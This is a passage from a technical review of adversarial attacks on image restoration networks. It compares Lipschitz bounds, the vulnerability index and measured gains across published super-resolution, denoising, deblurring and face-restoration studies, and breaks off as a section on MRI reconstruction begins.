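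ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Each of the block's two layers has a norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. The ReLUs' slopes lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between two slopes cannot exceed 1, and K is exactly 1. If the block used absolute values instead of ReLUs, the slopes could be 1 and −1, and the gain would reach 2. Ten such blocks in a row have a product bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but with ReLUs their gain is still at most 1.

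*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) bounds a network's true Lipschitz constant from below using the gradients at sampled inputs, and from above using the product of the per-layer constants. If an attack finds a gain of 3 and the product is 3,000, the true constant could be almost anywhere between the two.

Designers can force the upper bound down, but doing so reduces restoration quality. Shukla and Nair took DnCNN, a standard denoising network, removed its batch normalisation and rescaled every convolution to a norm of 1, so the product of the norms is also at most 1. On colour photographs with noise of 15 grey levels, the ordinary DnCNN reaches 33.63 dB and the rescaled one 24.84 dB. The noisy photographs are at about 24.6 dB, so the rescaled network hardly denoises them. A likely reason is that the product overestimates the true gain, so holding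 it at 1 pushes the gain for most patterns well below 1, including patterns that belong to the picture. Less restrictive designs lose much less quality, and some have a certifiable limit on the output change.

This kind of design also uses power iteration to estimate each layer's norm quickly. Shukla and Nair note that a network normalised with a few iterations has no certified bound, because the estimate approaches the norm from below.

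### The vulnerability index

Many published attacks report decibels instead of gains. In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi and colleagues wanted to compare 16 models from five tasks, including colorization and deblurring. Under the same L∞ budget, the attacks changed the inputs of some models much more than those of others, so the output PSNR alone would have been an unfair comparison. They defined the vulnerability index as

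VI = Qi / Qo

where Qi is the PSNR between clean and attacked inputs, and Qo is the PSNR between clean and attacked outputs. If a barely visible change to the input (high Qi) ruins the output (low Qo), VI is high. Random uniform noise gave values near 1, and the iterative gradient attack gave values well above 1 for most models.

The index can be checked against gain. Write the per-pixel gain as the RMS change in the output divided by the RMS change in the input. From the definition of PSNR, with the same maximum pixel value on both sides,

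Qi − Qo = 20·log₁₀(per-pixel gain)

Gain therefore depends on the difference between the two PSNR values, while VI uses their ratio.

| Qi | Qo | VI | Per-pixel gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 20 dB | 2.0 | 10 |
| 60 dB | 30 dB | 2.0 | 31.6 |
| 60 dB | 40 dB | 1.5 | 10 |
| 40 dB | 22 dB | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| 32 dB | 16 dB | 2.0 | 6.3 |

The models in the top two rows have the same VI, but one amplifies the perturbation three times as much as the other. An input change of 2.55 grey levels (40 dB) becomes an output change of 25.5 (20 dB) in one model, while a change of 0.255 (60 dB) becomes 8.1 (30 dB) in the other.

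The rows with a gain of 10 show the opposite problem. A linear model has the same gain for a given pattern at every strength, but its VI rises from 1.5 to 2 when the perturbation becomes ten times stronger. In the last two rows, the model with an input PSNR of 32 dB and an output PSNR of 16 dB has the higher VI, and so counts as more vulnerable, although it amplifies its perturbation less. The input PSNRs in both rows are possible under a budget of 8 grey levels, which allows any value from 30.07 dB upwards.

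The cause is the zero point of the decibel scale. 0 dB means an RMS difference equal to the full pixel range, which has no special significance for robustness. Doubling the assumed maximum pixel value would raise every PSNR by 6 dB. The difference Qi − Qo would stay the same, but a VI of 40/20 = 2 would become 46/26 = 1.77. This matters for medical scans, where researchers choose the maximum.

VI still has two sound uses. As long as both PSNRs are positive, a value above 1 means that the perturbation grew and a value below 1 means that it shrank. And if Qi is the same for all models, VI ranks them in the same order as gain. But the index was introduced because Qi differs between models, and in that case its ranking can be wrong. Subtracting the two PSNRs does correct for these differences.

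Choi and colleagues also calculated a version with SSIM in place of PSNR. The overall pattern was similar, but models that translate images, for example from horses to zebras, looked more vulnerable than super-resolution networks with PSNR and less vulnerable with SSIM. Choi and colleagues explain that attacks on the translation models mostly altered textures, while attacks on super-resolution produced noise-like damage, which people find more annoying and SSIM penalises more. An SSIM ratio is also overly sensitive when the output score is near zero. With an input score of 0.9, a fall in the output score from 0.06 to 0.03 doubles the index from 15 to 30, though both outputs are badly damaged.

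### From decibels to gain for EDSR

Choi and colleagues (2019) attacked EDSR, a super-resolution network with 43 million parameters that enlarges images fourfold in each direction. Their results provide a pair of measured values to convert. On the five images of Set5, with a budget of 8/255, the average PSNR was 41.37 dB between clean and attacked inputs and 17.05 dB between clean and attacked outputs.

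The difference is 24.32 dB, so the per-pixel gain is 10^(24.32/20) ≈ 16.4. In grey levels, an RMS change of about 2.2 in the input becomes about 35.8 in the output.

The gain in plain L2 norm is √16 = 4 times the per-pixel gain, or about 66, because L2 length is the RMS change times the square root of the number of values, and fourfold enlargement in each direction produces 16 times as many pixels. This value can be compared with a Lipschitz constant, but even the simplest enlargement, which repeats each pixel in a 4 × 4 block, has an L2 gain of 4. EDSR's gain is again about 16 times as large as that of simple repetition. For denoisers, whose input and output have the same size, both kinds of gain are equal.

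Converting the published decibel values to gains is only illustrative, because the values are averages over images. Averaging decibels gives the geometric mean of the gains. For two images with gains of 4 and 64, the geometric mean is 16, which is less than half the ordinary mean of 34 and a quarter of the larger gain.

The input change of 2.2 grey levels is well below the budget of 8 because many pixels moved back and forth over the 50 steps of 0.16 grey levels and ended close to where they started. Dividing the output change by the budget would understate the gain as 35.8/8 ≈ 4.5, so the calculation has to use the perturbation the attack actually produced. The attack maximised the output change, rather than the gain, under an L∞ limit, so some smaller perturbation may have a gain higher than 16.4.

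### A robustness index without an attack

The same 2019 paper offers a measure that requires no search for a perturbation. Choi and colleagues adapted it from CLEVER, a method for classifiers that estimates robustness from the size of gradients near an image. For one low-resolution image y, the calculation is:

1. Draw 1,024 random perturbations, each changing every pixel by at most one grey level.
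2. At each perturbed image, compute the gradient of the output distance ‖f(y+δ) − f(y)‖₂ with respect to the input pixels.
3. Add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is its L1 norm.
4. Take the largest of the 1,024 sums as the robustness index. Despite the name, a high value means a vulnerable model.

The L1 norm suits an L∞ budget. If the gradient for three pixels is (3, −2, 1) and each pixel may change by at most 0.1, an attacker increases the distance most by changing them by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The distance then grows by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6, which is the budget times the L1 norm. The index therefore estimates how fast an attack could push the output away.

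Choi and colleagues plotted the index against the PSNR between clean and attacked outputs for eight networks and the 100 photographs in BSD100. They reported a strong correlation but gave no coefficient. ESRGAN, a network trained to produce sharp textures, had the highest indices and the lowest PSNR. The index also indicated which photographs were most vulnerable for a given network. The pattern held at budgets of one, two and four grey levels.

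That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the index and the attack both rely on the gradients of the same output distance. If a network's gradients were misleadingly small, the index would be low and the attack would fail, so the two would still agree. The maximum over 1,024 samples is also only a lower bound on the steepest gradient in the neighbourhood.

The index also depends on image size, so indices are comparable only between images of the same size. For a model that returns its input unchanged, the L1 norm of the gradient is about 0.87·√N for an image with N pixel values. That is 87 for a grey image of 100 × 100 pixels and 173 for one of 200 × 200, although the gain is 1 in both cases.

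### Stability bounds for flow-based restoration

Hotegni and colleagues measured gain on a larger scale to test LipsFlower, their method for making face restoration less sensitive. LipsFlower builds on flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity for every pixel. Restoration starts from an initial image at time 0 and follows these velocities to a clean face at time 1. The Flow-from-Y variant starts from the degraded photograph plus a little random noise. The conditional variant, which they implement with the BayesFlow software framework, starts from pure random noise, and the network receives the photograph as input at every step.

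Their theory bounds the gain in both cases. Let a be the Lipschitz constant of the velocity with respect to the evolving image. In Flow-from-Y, the same noise goes into both runs, so a perturbation δ places them ‖δ‖ apart at the start. Two images at distance d have velocities that differ by at most a·d. The distance therefore grows no faster than a debt with continuous compound interest at rate a, and after one unit of time

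‖change in restoration‖ ≤ eᵃ·‖δ‖

In the conditional variant, both runs start from the same noise, so their initial distance is zero. The photograph pushes them apart along the way. If b is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity with respect to the photograph, the bound is

‖change in restoration‖ ≤ (b/a)·(eᵃ − 1)·‖δ‖

A small b does not guarantee stability. With b = 0.1 and a = 5, the bound is still 2.9, because the network can amplify a small push over the rest of the path.

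The bounds are tight for some velocity fields and very loose for others. If the velocity is a times the current image, distances grow by a factor of exactly eᵃ. If it is −a times the current image, the Lipschitz constant is the same but distances shrink by that factor. For a = 5, the gain is about 148 in the first case and about 1/148 in the second.

LipsFlower uses two controls to keep a and b low. Its network architecture limits amplification, for example by estimating the norms of its linear layers and scaling down those that are too large. Training also uses a one-step attack to search for perturbations that change the velocity strongly, and applies a penalty if the velocity's gain exceeds 12. Neither control guarantees a value for a. Even if the penalty had kept a at 12 everywhere, the bound for Flow-from-Y would be e¹² ≈ 163,000. The largest gain that Hotegni and colleagues observed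 for that variant was 1.16, so the bounds explain the design but are of little use for predicting the measured gains.

### Average and tail gain in the LipsFlower test

The test used 3,000 pairs of degraded and clean faces at 512 × 512 pixels. Hotegni and colleagues attacked every model separately on every face, with an RMS budget of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or 2.55 grey levels. They repeated the test with an L∞ budget of the same size. They calculated the gain from the actual input change after clipping and rounding to whole grey levels.

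They summarised the 3,000 gains of each model in four ways. The mean describes average behaviour. The 95th percentile is the gain that only the worst 150 faces exceed. The mean of the worst 5% averages the gains of those 150 faces, so it depends on how large they are. The maximum comes from a single face and tends to rise with the number of faces in the test, so maxima from tests of different sizes are not comparable. A fifth measure, LPIPS drift, is the LPIPS distance between the clean and attacked outputs, not divided by the size of the perturbation.

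The results for nine of the twelve models under the RMS budget were:

| Model | Mean gain | 95th percentile | Mean of worst 5% | Maximum | LPIPS drift (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN | 3.01 | 5.13 | 5.66 | 7.53 | 110.6 |
| OSDFace | 4.99 | 6.49 | 6.90 | 8.13 | 186.7 |
| ELIR | 12.82 | 23.03 | 25.70 | 36.00 | 459.2 |
| PMRF | 0.47 | 1.11 | 1.46 | 2.91 | 9.0 |
| Flow-from-Y | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.74 | 15.8 |
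| LipsFlower (Flow-from-Y) | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| DiffBIR | 0.90 | 2.05 | 2.89 | 10.28 | 14.7 |
| BayesFlow | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| LipsFlower (BayesFlow) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.6 |

PMRF, which moves an averaged estimate of the face towards realistic faces, has the same mean gain as the Flow-from-Y variant of LipsFlower. But the gain on its worst 5% of faces is twice as high, and its maximum gain is two and a half times as high. The means match because PMRF does better on the other 95%, where its gain averages about 0.42 against 0.46 for LipsFlower. Under the L∞ budget, PMRF's mean is slightly better, at 0.47 against 0.48, but its worst 5% average 1.36 against 0.73.

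Which model is more robust depends on the use. For someone who restores a large album and can tolerate a few odd results, PMRF is at least as good. If each face matters, as in identifying a person, the tail is more important than the mean, and LipsFlower does better. PMRF also has the lower LPIPS drift, so the perceptual measure gives the same ranking as the mean here.

DiffBIR and OSDFace differ more. DiffBIR's mean gain is less than a fifth of OSDFace's, but its maximum gain is higher. Reporting only the mean or only the maximum would mislead readers about one of the two models.

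LipsFlower improves on plain Flow-from-Y in every column. Compared with plain BayesFlow, it lowers the maximum from 0.95 to 0.56 and the LPIPS drift by 43%, but its mean and 95th percentile are slightly higher. When Hotegni and colleagues add only the training penalty to the standard Flow-from-Y network, the maximum also falls, from 1.74 to 1.58, but the mean rises from 0.525 to 0.559. The new architecture without the penalty lowers the mean to 0.486 and the maximum to 1.31, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

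The lower sensitivity comes with worse restorations of undisturbed photographs:

| Model | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Identity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-from-Y | 25.78 dB | 0.350 | 37.1 | 30.6° |
| LipsFlower (Flow-from-Y) | 25.48 dB | 0.388 | 40.8 | 34.1° |
| BayesFlow | 25.73 dB | 0.330 | 40.2 | 32.0° |
| LipsFlower (BayesFlow) | 23.41 dB | 0.508 | 57.0 | 36.1° |

Identity error is the angle between the features that a face-recognition network computes from the restored face and from the true one. Flow-from-Y loses only 0.31 dB of PSNR, but its restored faces resemble the true person less. The conditional variant loses 2.32 dB, and its LPIPS rises by more than half. This variant may be stable partly because it restores less detail, like the model that always returns grey.

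### Limits of the query-based attack

All these gains come from the query-based attack SPSA. In each iteration, it draws a random pattern v of +1s and −1s and runs the model twice, once with a small multiple of v added to the current input and once with it subtracted. It then moves the input in the direction that gave the larger output distance. Hotegni and colleagues used 20 iterations with two queries each.

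That is very little for an image of 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, which has 786,432 values. If the attack builds its perturbation from 20 random patterns, the part of any particular direction that it can reproduce is about √(20/786,432), or 0.5%. Suppose a restorer amplifies one pattern twentyfold and has a gain of 0.47 for everything else. The attack's perturbation would contain about 0.5% of the dangerous pattern, and the measured gain would be

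√(0.47² + (20 × 0.005)²) ≈ 0.48

The calculation treats the restorer as linear, but it shows how such an attack could miss a severe weakness and give a gain close to that for random noise.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran SPSA on a classifier with far more samples, using a batch size of 8,192 for 40 iterations. The attack was still slightly weaker than projected gradient descent, with the classifier keeping 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under projected gradient descent. Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the main purpose of gradient-free attacks is to expose gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although damaging perturbations exist. A gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based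 one is strong evidence of masking. Hotegni and colleagues report no gradient-based attack on the complete restoration process, so their results don't allow that comparison.

SPSA allowed the same attack on twelve very different models. The high gains in the table are reliable, because a better attack could only raise them. ELIR, for example, amplifies some perturbations by a factor of 12.8 on average. The low gains are less certain. A mean of 0.47 shows that SPSA found little amplification with 40 queries per face, but a gradient-based attack might find much more, and it might not raise the gains of PMRF and LipsFlower equally.

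## What have attacks on super-resolution and denoising models shown?

Since 2019, gradient-based attacks have damaged the output of nearly every restoration network researchers have tested, using input changes that are hard to see. Super-resolution networks amplify these changes most. Denoisers amplify them far less but still lose several decibels of PSNR. The published numbers also depend on how thoroughly each attack searched and what it measured, so a lower PSNR in one paper than in another does not always mean a weaker network.

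### Eight super-resolution networks in 2019

In 2019, Choi and colleagues attacked eight networks that enlarge images fourfold in each direction and, for comparison, bicubic interpolation. They used the weights that each network's developers had released and the standard test sets Set5, Set14 and BSD100, which contain 5, 14 and 100 images. They ran the 50-step attack described earlier with L∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 grey levels.

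The table gives their results for BSD100 at an attack budget of 8 grey levels. PSNR is measured between the outputs for clean and attacked inputs, and the last column expresses it as an RMS change.

| Network | Parameters | Layers | GAN training | PSNR | RMS change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 16.7 million | 351 | Yes | 9.57 dB | 85 |
| RRDB | 16.7 million | 351 | No | 14.59 dB | 48 |
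| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 million | 95 | Yes | 15.02 dB | 45 |
| RCAN | 15.6 million | 815 | No | 15.89 dB | 41 |
| EDSR | 43.1 million | 69 | No | 16.14 dB | 40 |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 million | 37 | No | 19.19 dB | 28 |
| CARN | 1.1 million | 34 | No | 19.40 dB | 27 |
| CARN-M | 0.3 million | 43 | No | 26.66 dB | 12 |

ESRGAN's output moved by 85 grey levels, more than the 74 that separated a plain grey image from a photograph in the earlier example. This change is too large to be explained by a switch between two plausible textures. Most of the other networks produced patterns that look like fingerprints.

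ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure, but only ESRGAN was trained with a generative adversarial network (GAN) method, and its output changed 1.8 times as much under attack. In GAN training, a second network learns to tell restored images from real photographs, and the restorer learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real, which favours sharp textures. Choi and colleagues suggest that a network trained to produce sharp textures also sharpens the perturbation.

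Larger networks also tended to be more vulnerable. The best evidence comes from EDSR and its smaller version, EDSR-baseline, because they share a design. Under attack, EDSR's output moved 1.4 times as far as EDSR-baseline's. The trend is weaker across different designs. EDSR has almost three times as many parameters as RCAN but suffered slightly less damage, and CARN-M has more layers than CARN but suffered less than half as much.

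A further experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that depth might matter because a perturbation spreads further with every convolutional layer. They perturbed only the central quarter of each image and measured the damage outside it, and the networks ranked in the same order as before.

An attacker does not need to compute a new perturbation for every image. Choi and colleagues also searched for a single perturbation that damages all 100 images in BSD100. This universal perturbation did slightly less harm than perturbations made for each image. One they computed for RCAN also damaged images from Set14, which they had not used in the search.

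### Transfer between networks

A perturbation transfers if it degrades the output of a network other than the one it was computed for. Choi and colleagues fed each network's perturbed BSD100 images to the other seven networks. Perturbations made for CARN lowered EDSR's output to 24.12 dB, while those made for EDSR itself lowered it to 16.14 dB. Perturbations made for RCAN transferred worst and left EDSR at 30.57 dB.

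Perturbations made for the other seven networks all worked on ESRGAN, bringing it down to between 15.15 and 18.94 dB. Each of them did more damage to ESRGAN than CARN's own perturbations did to CARN. At the other extreme, CARN-M stayed above 33 dB under every perturbation made for another network.

Choi and colleagues did not include random noise in this comparison, so some of the damage to ESRGAN's output may come from a general tendency to amplify fine patterns rather than from a weakness it shares with the other networks.

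### Targeted attacks

An attacker may want a particular false image instead of a generally bad one. For this attack, Choi and colleagues reversed the direction of the search, so that each step changed the input to bring the output closer to the restoration of a chosen target image. They used a budget of 16 grey levels, twice the budget in the table.

One attack on 4PP-EUSR used two neighbouring video frames, one showing a man with his eyes open and the other with them half closed. The attacked input still looked more like the open-eyed frame, but 10 of 20 observers said that the eyes in the enlarged output were closed. Another attack, on ESRGAN, used a photograph of a score card showing the number 87. All 20 observers read the number in the output as 89.

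These two examples use hand-picked images, and each target differed from the original only in a small detail. They show that such changes are possible, but not how often an attack would succeed or whether it could produce a very different target. Output PSNR would be a poor measure of this kind of damage, because turning a 7 into a 9 changes few pixels.

### Sixteen models on five tasks

Two years later, in *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi and colleagues extended the test to colorization, deblurring, denoising and image translation, alongside super-resolution. They compared two attacks, each with 50 steps and a budget of 8 grey levels. I-FGSM is an iterative gradient attack. The feature disruptive attack (FDA) doesn't use the output and is designed to flatten the activations inside the network.

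Whether a model appeared robust could depend on the attack. The deblurring network DeepDeblur had a vulnerability index close to 1 under FDA, which is about what random noise gives, but a much higher index under I-FGSM. Testing with FDA alone would have made the network look robust.

GAN training again made a model more vulnerable, as attacks damaged SRGAN's images more than those of SRResNet, which has the same structure but no GAN training. Training data also mattered. Among image translation networks with the same structure and training method, the one that turns apples into oranges was the least vulnerable and the one that turns horses into zebras was the most. Choi and colleagues suggest that the first network mainly recolours red regions, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.

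The most damaging frequencies also differed by task. Smooth, broad perturbations, limited to the lowest quarter of the spatial frequencies in each direction, degraded DeepDeblur's output more than perturbations limited to the highest quarter. Super-resolution networks were more vulnerable to the high-frequency attack. These networks use fine detail in the small image to work out what is missing, so one false detail there can lead to many in the output.

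Denoising was the exception. Choi and colleagues tested three versions of DnCNN, and neither attack raised the vulnerability index clearly above 1. Their explanation is that a denoiser learns to remove whatever does not belong to the picture, including the perturbation, while the other networks learn to recover hidden information and amplify the perturbation in the process.

### Why a later attack on denoisers succeeded

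In 2022, Yan and colleagues also attacked DnCNN with their zero-mean attack, which maximises attacked error, and called it vulnerable. The table shows the PSNR of the restored images against the true ones. The total noise level is at most 25 grey levels in every column, and attack sizes are RMS values in grey levels.

| Test set | Random normal noise | Random uniform noise | Attack of size 5 | Attack of size 7 |
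|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set68, grey | 29.16 dB | 29.15 dB | 24.26 dB | 23.12 dB |
| Set12, grey | 30.39 dB | 30.41 dB | 24.32 dB | 22.96 dB |
| BSD68, colour | 31.25 dB | 31.17 dB | 27.44 dB | 26.08 dB |

Replacing Gaussian noise with uniform noise changes the result by less than 0.1 dB. Replacing part of the noise with an attack found in only five search steps lowers the result by 3.8 to 7.4 dB.

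Most of the apparent conflict with the 2021 study comes from using different measures. The vulnerability index depends on how much an attack shifts the output, while Yan and colleagues report the error under attack. Because a denoiser's error is small without an attack, even a modest shift increases it by a large proportion.

The Set68 results show how a denoiser can lose 5 dB of accuracy and still look safe on the vulnerability index compared with a super-resolution network. The RMS error is 8.9 grey levels without an attack and 15.6 with an attack of size 5. By the triangle inequality, the output shift must be at least 15.6 − 8.9 = 6.7 grey levels, which means a gain of at least 1.3 and an index of at least 1.08. If the shift is at right angles to the clean error, it is about 12.8 grey levels, which means a gain of 2.6 and an index of about 1.3. The values for EDSR on Set5 give a per-pixel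 gain of 16 and an index of 2.4. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages over images.

The perturbations also differed. Choi and colleagues noticed that their attacks on DnCNN added visible clusters of coloured pixels to the input, because the denoiser removes finer patterns. A denoiser that preserves such a cluster as image content outputs it at about its original strength, which gives an index near 1. The zero-mean constraint probably explains only part of the difference, because it still allows clusters that cancel each other out.

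The networks also differed. Yan and colleagues trained theirs on noise of up to 25 grey levels, while two of the three in the 2021 study were trained on noise of up to 55. Neither paper reports trying both attacks on the same network, a test that would separate these causes.

*Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (2023) provides further evidence that denoisers are vulnerable. Its attack also maximises the distance between the denoised image and the true image, while preserving the level and distribution of the noise. It reduced the PSNR after denoising by more than 4 dB and caused obvious artifacts.

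### Transformers and the number of steps

By 2023, many of the best restoration networks were transformers, which use attention to decide which parts of the data to combine. Some studies had found that transformers make more robust classifiers than convolutional networks. In *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023) tested whether this advantage extends to deblurring. They attacked Restormer, a transformer, and two simplified versions of it, the Baseline network and NAFNet. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 8 grey levels, in steps of 2.55.

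The table shows the PSNR against the true image under projected gradient descent, on the 1,111 test photographs of the GoPro deblurring set.

| Network | No attack | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 dB | 11.41 dB | 9.04 dB | 7.58 dB |
| Baseline | 32.48 dB | 10.15 dB | 8.71 dB | 7.85 dB |
| NAFNet | 32.87 dB | 10.27 dB | 8.66 dB | 5.95 dB |

After ten steps, all three networks score below the 10.8 dB of the plain grey image in the earlier example. This contradicts the idea that transformers are robust at image restoration in general. It does not show that they are less robust than convolutional networks, because no older convolutional network was tested under the same attack.

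The ranking changes with the number of attack steps. Restormer is the most robust of the three models after 5 steps, but the Baseline network is slightly ahead after 20. PSNR is still falling after 20 steps, so none of these values can be taken as the worst case.

A short attack can give a very misleading ranking of networks. A fourth network, an intermediate design between the Baseline network and NAFNet, scored 25.14 dB after one step of CosPGD with changes limited to 2 grey levels, while the Baseline network scored 21.38 dB and NAFNet 22.54 dB. After three steps it had dropped to 10.37 dB, while the other two were still at 17.19 and 18.80 dB. CosPGD is a variant of the attack that gives more weight to pixels where the output is still close to the truth.

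Agnihotri and colleagues then retrained the networks on batches in which half the images were attacked. Under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, Restormer improved to 21.58 dB, while the Baseline network and NAFNet reached only 12.24 and 12.73 dB. The researchers suggest that Restormer's form of attention or its greater capacity may explain the difference, but their experiments do not separate the two.

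### Arbitrary-scale super-resolution

The 2019 networks each enlarged images by a fixed factor, whereas LIIF, a later design, can enlarge them by any factor. Its first part turns the small image into a grid of features, and its second part uses those features to compute the colour at any position in the image. Computing the colour at more positions produces a larger image.

Attacking the full output takes a lot of computation at large scales, because each step has to compute every pixel. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*, attack only a sample of the output. They divide the output into as many blocks as the low-resolution input has pixels, pick four random positions in each block, and maximise the colour change at those positions. This was nearly as effective as attacking the full output for LIIF at fourfold enlargement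 on BSD100, where it lowered the PSNR between clean and attacked outputs to 16.62 dB, compared with 16.37 dB for the full attack.

The same perturbed images degraded LIIF's output at every scale. Its PSNR was 17.85 dB at twofold enlargement and 17.75 dB at thirtyfold. When LIIF enlarged the images by only 1%, its output had a PSNR of 27.10 dB, compared with 38.36 dB for the inputs. The network therefore amplifies perturbations even when it adds almost no pixels.

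In a survey, 60 people compared ten pairs of small images, one clean and one attacked. They preferred the clean image in 26.5% of cases and the attacked one in 29.0%, and could not decide in the rest. After enlargement, they preferred the clean version in 84.3% of cases. The attack also reduced the accuracy of a text-recognition program, which was right on 43.4% of images after ordinary enlargement and 26.4% after an attack.

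Huang and colleagues compared three networks at a stated budget of 8/255. CiaoSR, with 12.35 dB at fourfold enlargement, looks much more vulnerable than LIIF, but it must also have received a larger perturbation. LIIF's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so 8/255 is only 4 grey levels. CiaoSR's input PSNR of 32.80 dB corresponds to an RMS change of 5.8 grey levels, which a budget of 4 would not allow.

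Huang and colleagues also attacked LIIF at other budgets, which makes a fairer comparison possible. All values are for fourfold enlargement on BSD100.

| Network and stated budget | Input PSNR | Output PSNR | Per-pixel gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIIF, 1/255 | 54.75 dB | 35.77 dB | 8.9 |
| LIIF, 2/255 | 49.15 dB | 27.14 dB | 12.6 |
| LIIF, 4/255 | 43.77 dB | 20.36 dB | 14.8 |
| LIIF, 8/255 | 38.36 dB | 16.62 dB | 12.2 |
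| LIIF, 16/255 | 32.52 dB | 14.63 dB | 7.8 |
| CiaoSR, 8/255 | 32.80 dB | 12.35 dB | 10.5 |

The input changes by almost the same amount in the last two rows. CiaoSR is still the more vulnerable network, but its output PSNR is 2.3 dB lower than LIIF's instead of 4.3 dB. Comparing gains at the stated budget of 8/255 would reverse the ranking, since LIIF's gain there is 12.2. Its gain is highest at 4/255 and then falls, probably because pixel values cannot leave the legal range and a badly damaged image has less room to change.

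The size of the steps matters as much as their number. When Huang and colleagues used equal steps, each the budget divided by the number of steps, LIIF's score at eightfold enlargement was 22.87 dB. When they started with large steps and shrank them, the score was 17.07 dB, which means nearly twice the RMS error. The 2019 study used equal steps, so its figures may understate the damage possible within the same budget. The evidence is indirect, because Huang and colleagues compared the step sizes on only one network and used their own sampled loss.

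### Recent architectures

In *RefSR-Adv*, Dai and Jiang (2026) attacked networks that borrow texture from a second input, a sharp photograph of a similar scene. This input is usually called the reference image, but "guide photo" is clearer because it is not the true image. Dai and Jiang changed the guide photo by up to 8 grey levels over 50 steps and left the small image untouched.

The table shows their results on the CUFED5 test set, as PSNR against the true image. The last column gives the drop for a version of each network without GAN training.

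| Network | Architecture | Clean | Attacked | Drop | Drop without GAN training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | Transformer | 25.40 dB | 21.84 dB | 3.56 dB | 3.44 dB |
| MASA | Convolutional | 24.65 dB | 19.69 dB | 4.96 dB | 2.80 dB |
| DATSR | Transformer | 27.76 dB | 17.12 dB | 10.64 dB | 10.14 dB |
| SSMTF | Mamba | 28.13 dB | 18.88 dB | 9.25 dB | 9.46 dB |

The most and least affected networks are both transformers, so the type of architecture does not predict how much an attack affects a network. Dai and Jiang attribute the differences to how the networks use the guide photo. TTSR and MASA shrink it first, which blurs away much of the perturbation, while DATSR and SSMTF use it at full resolution.

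GAN training made a large difference to the drop only for MASA. For SSMTF, the drop was slightly larger without it. This makes the ESRGAN result less likely to be a general rule, although attacking the guide photo is a different test from attacking the image being enlarged.

Dai and Jiang leave out diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it over many steps. The LipsFlower test by Hotegni and colleagues covers one diffusion restorer, DiffBIR, and several flow-based ones. But its short query-based search was much weaker than the gradient-based attacks in this section, so DiffBIR's low mean gain is not evidence that diffusion models are more robust than EDSR.

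### Comparing results across papers

The studies differ in almost every setting that affects the result:

| Study | Task | Budget in grey levels | Steps | Output PSNR measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 2019 | Super-resolution | L∞, 1 to 32 | 50, equal | Clean output |
| Choi and colleagues, 2021 | Five tasks | L∞, 8 in the main test | 50, equal | Clean output |
| Yan and colleagues | Denoising | L2, RMS of 3 to 7 | 5 | True image |
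| Agnihotri and colleagues | Deblurring | L∞, about 8 | 5 to 20 | True image |
| Huang and colleagues | Arbitrary-scale super-resolution | L∞, 4 for LIIF at a stated 8/255 | Shrinking | Clean output |
| Dai and Jiang | Super-resolution with a guide photo | L∞, 8 on the guide photo | 50 | True image |

The last column matters less when the damage is severe. Restormer's clean error is 6.4 grey levels, and its error after 20 steps is about 107. By the triangle inequality, the attack shifts its output by between about 100 and 113 grey levels, so the PSNR against the clean output would be between 7.1 and 8.1 dB, close to the published 7.58. For the attack of size 5 on Set68, the same calculation gives a shift of anywhere from 7 to 24 grey levels, or 31.6 to 20.3 dB, so the denoiser results cannot be converted precisely in this way.

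Perturbation budgets are comparable only after conversion to the same pixel scale, and even then two attacks may use different amounts of the same budget. Input PSNR is a better guide. By the earlier conversion, the attack on EDSR on Set5 produced an RMS change of 2.2 grey levels in the input and 35.8 in the output. The attack on LIIF, with a stated budget of 8/255, changed the input by 3.3 and the output by 28.4. Both networks enlarged the same five photographs fourfold, and both output PSNRs compare clean and attacked outputs. EDSR's output changed more even though its input changed less, so the size of the perturbation cannot explain its worse result. However, the two attacks used different search methods, and a better search might find more damage in LIIF.

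The 2019 figures are still valid lower bounds on the damage an attack can do to EDSR and ESRGAN. CARN-M's 26.66 dB is much weaker evidence of robustness, because it comes from a single search with 50 small, equal steps.

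## Are learned reconstruction methods less robust than classical ones?

The evidence does not show that neural networks as a class reconstruct images less robustly than classical methods. Antun, Renna and colleagues concluded in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) that networks are typically less robust, but they computed perturbations only for the networks. Two later groups also attacked classical methods and found that these could suffer about as much.

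### Reconstructing a scan from few measurements

An MRI scanner doesn't record pixels. It measures the spatial frequencies of the image in sequence, which takes time, so a faster scan skips some of them. At fourfold acceleration it measures about a quarter. The measurements are y = Ax + e, where A computes the frequencies of the image x and keeps the chosen ones, and e is noise. Many images fit the same y, so a reconstruction method needs some rule for choosing among them. Total-variation minimisation takes the image with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels:

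minimise ‖∇x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η

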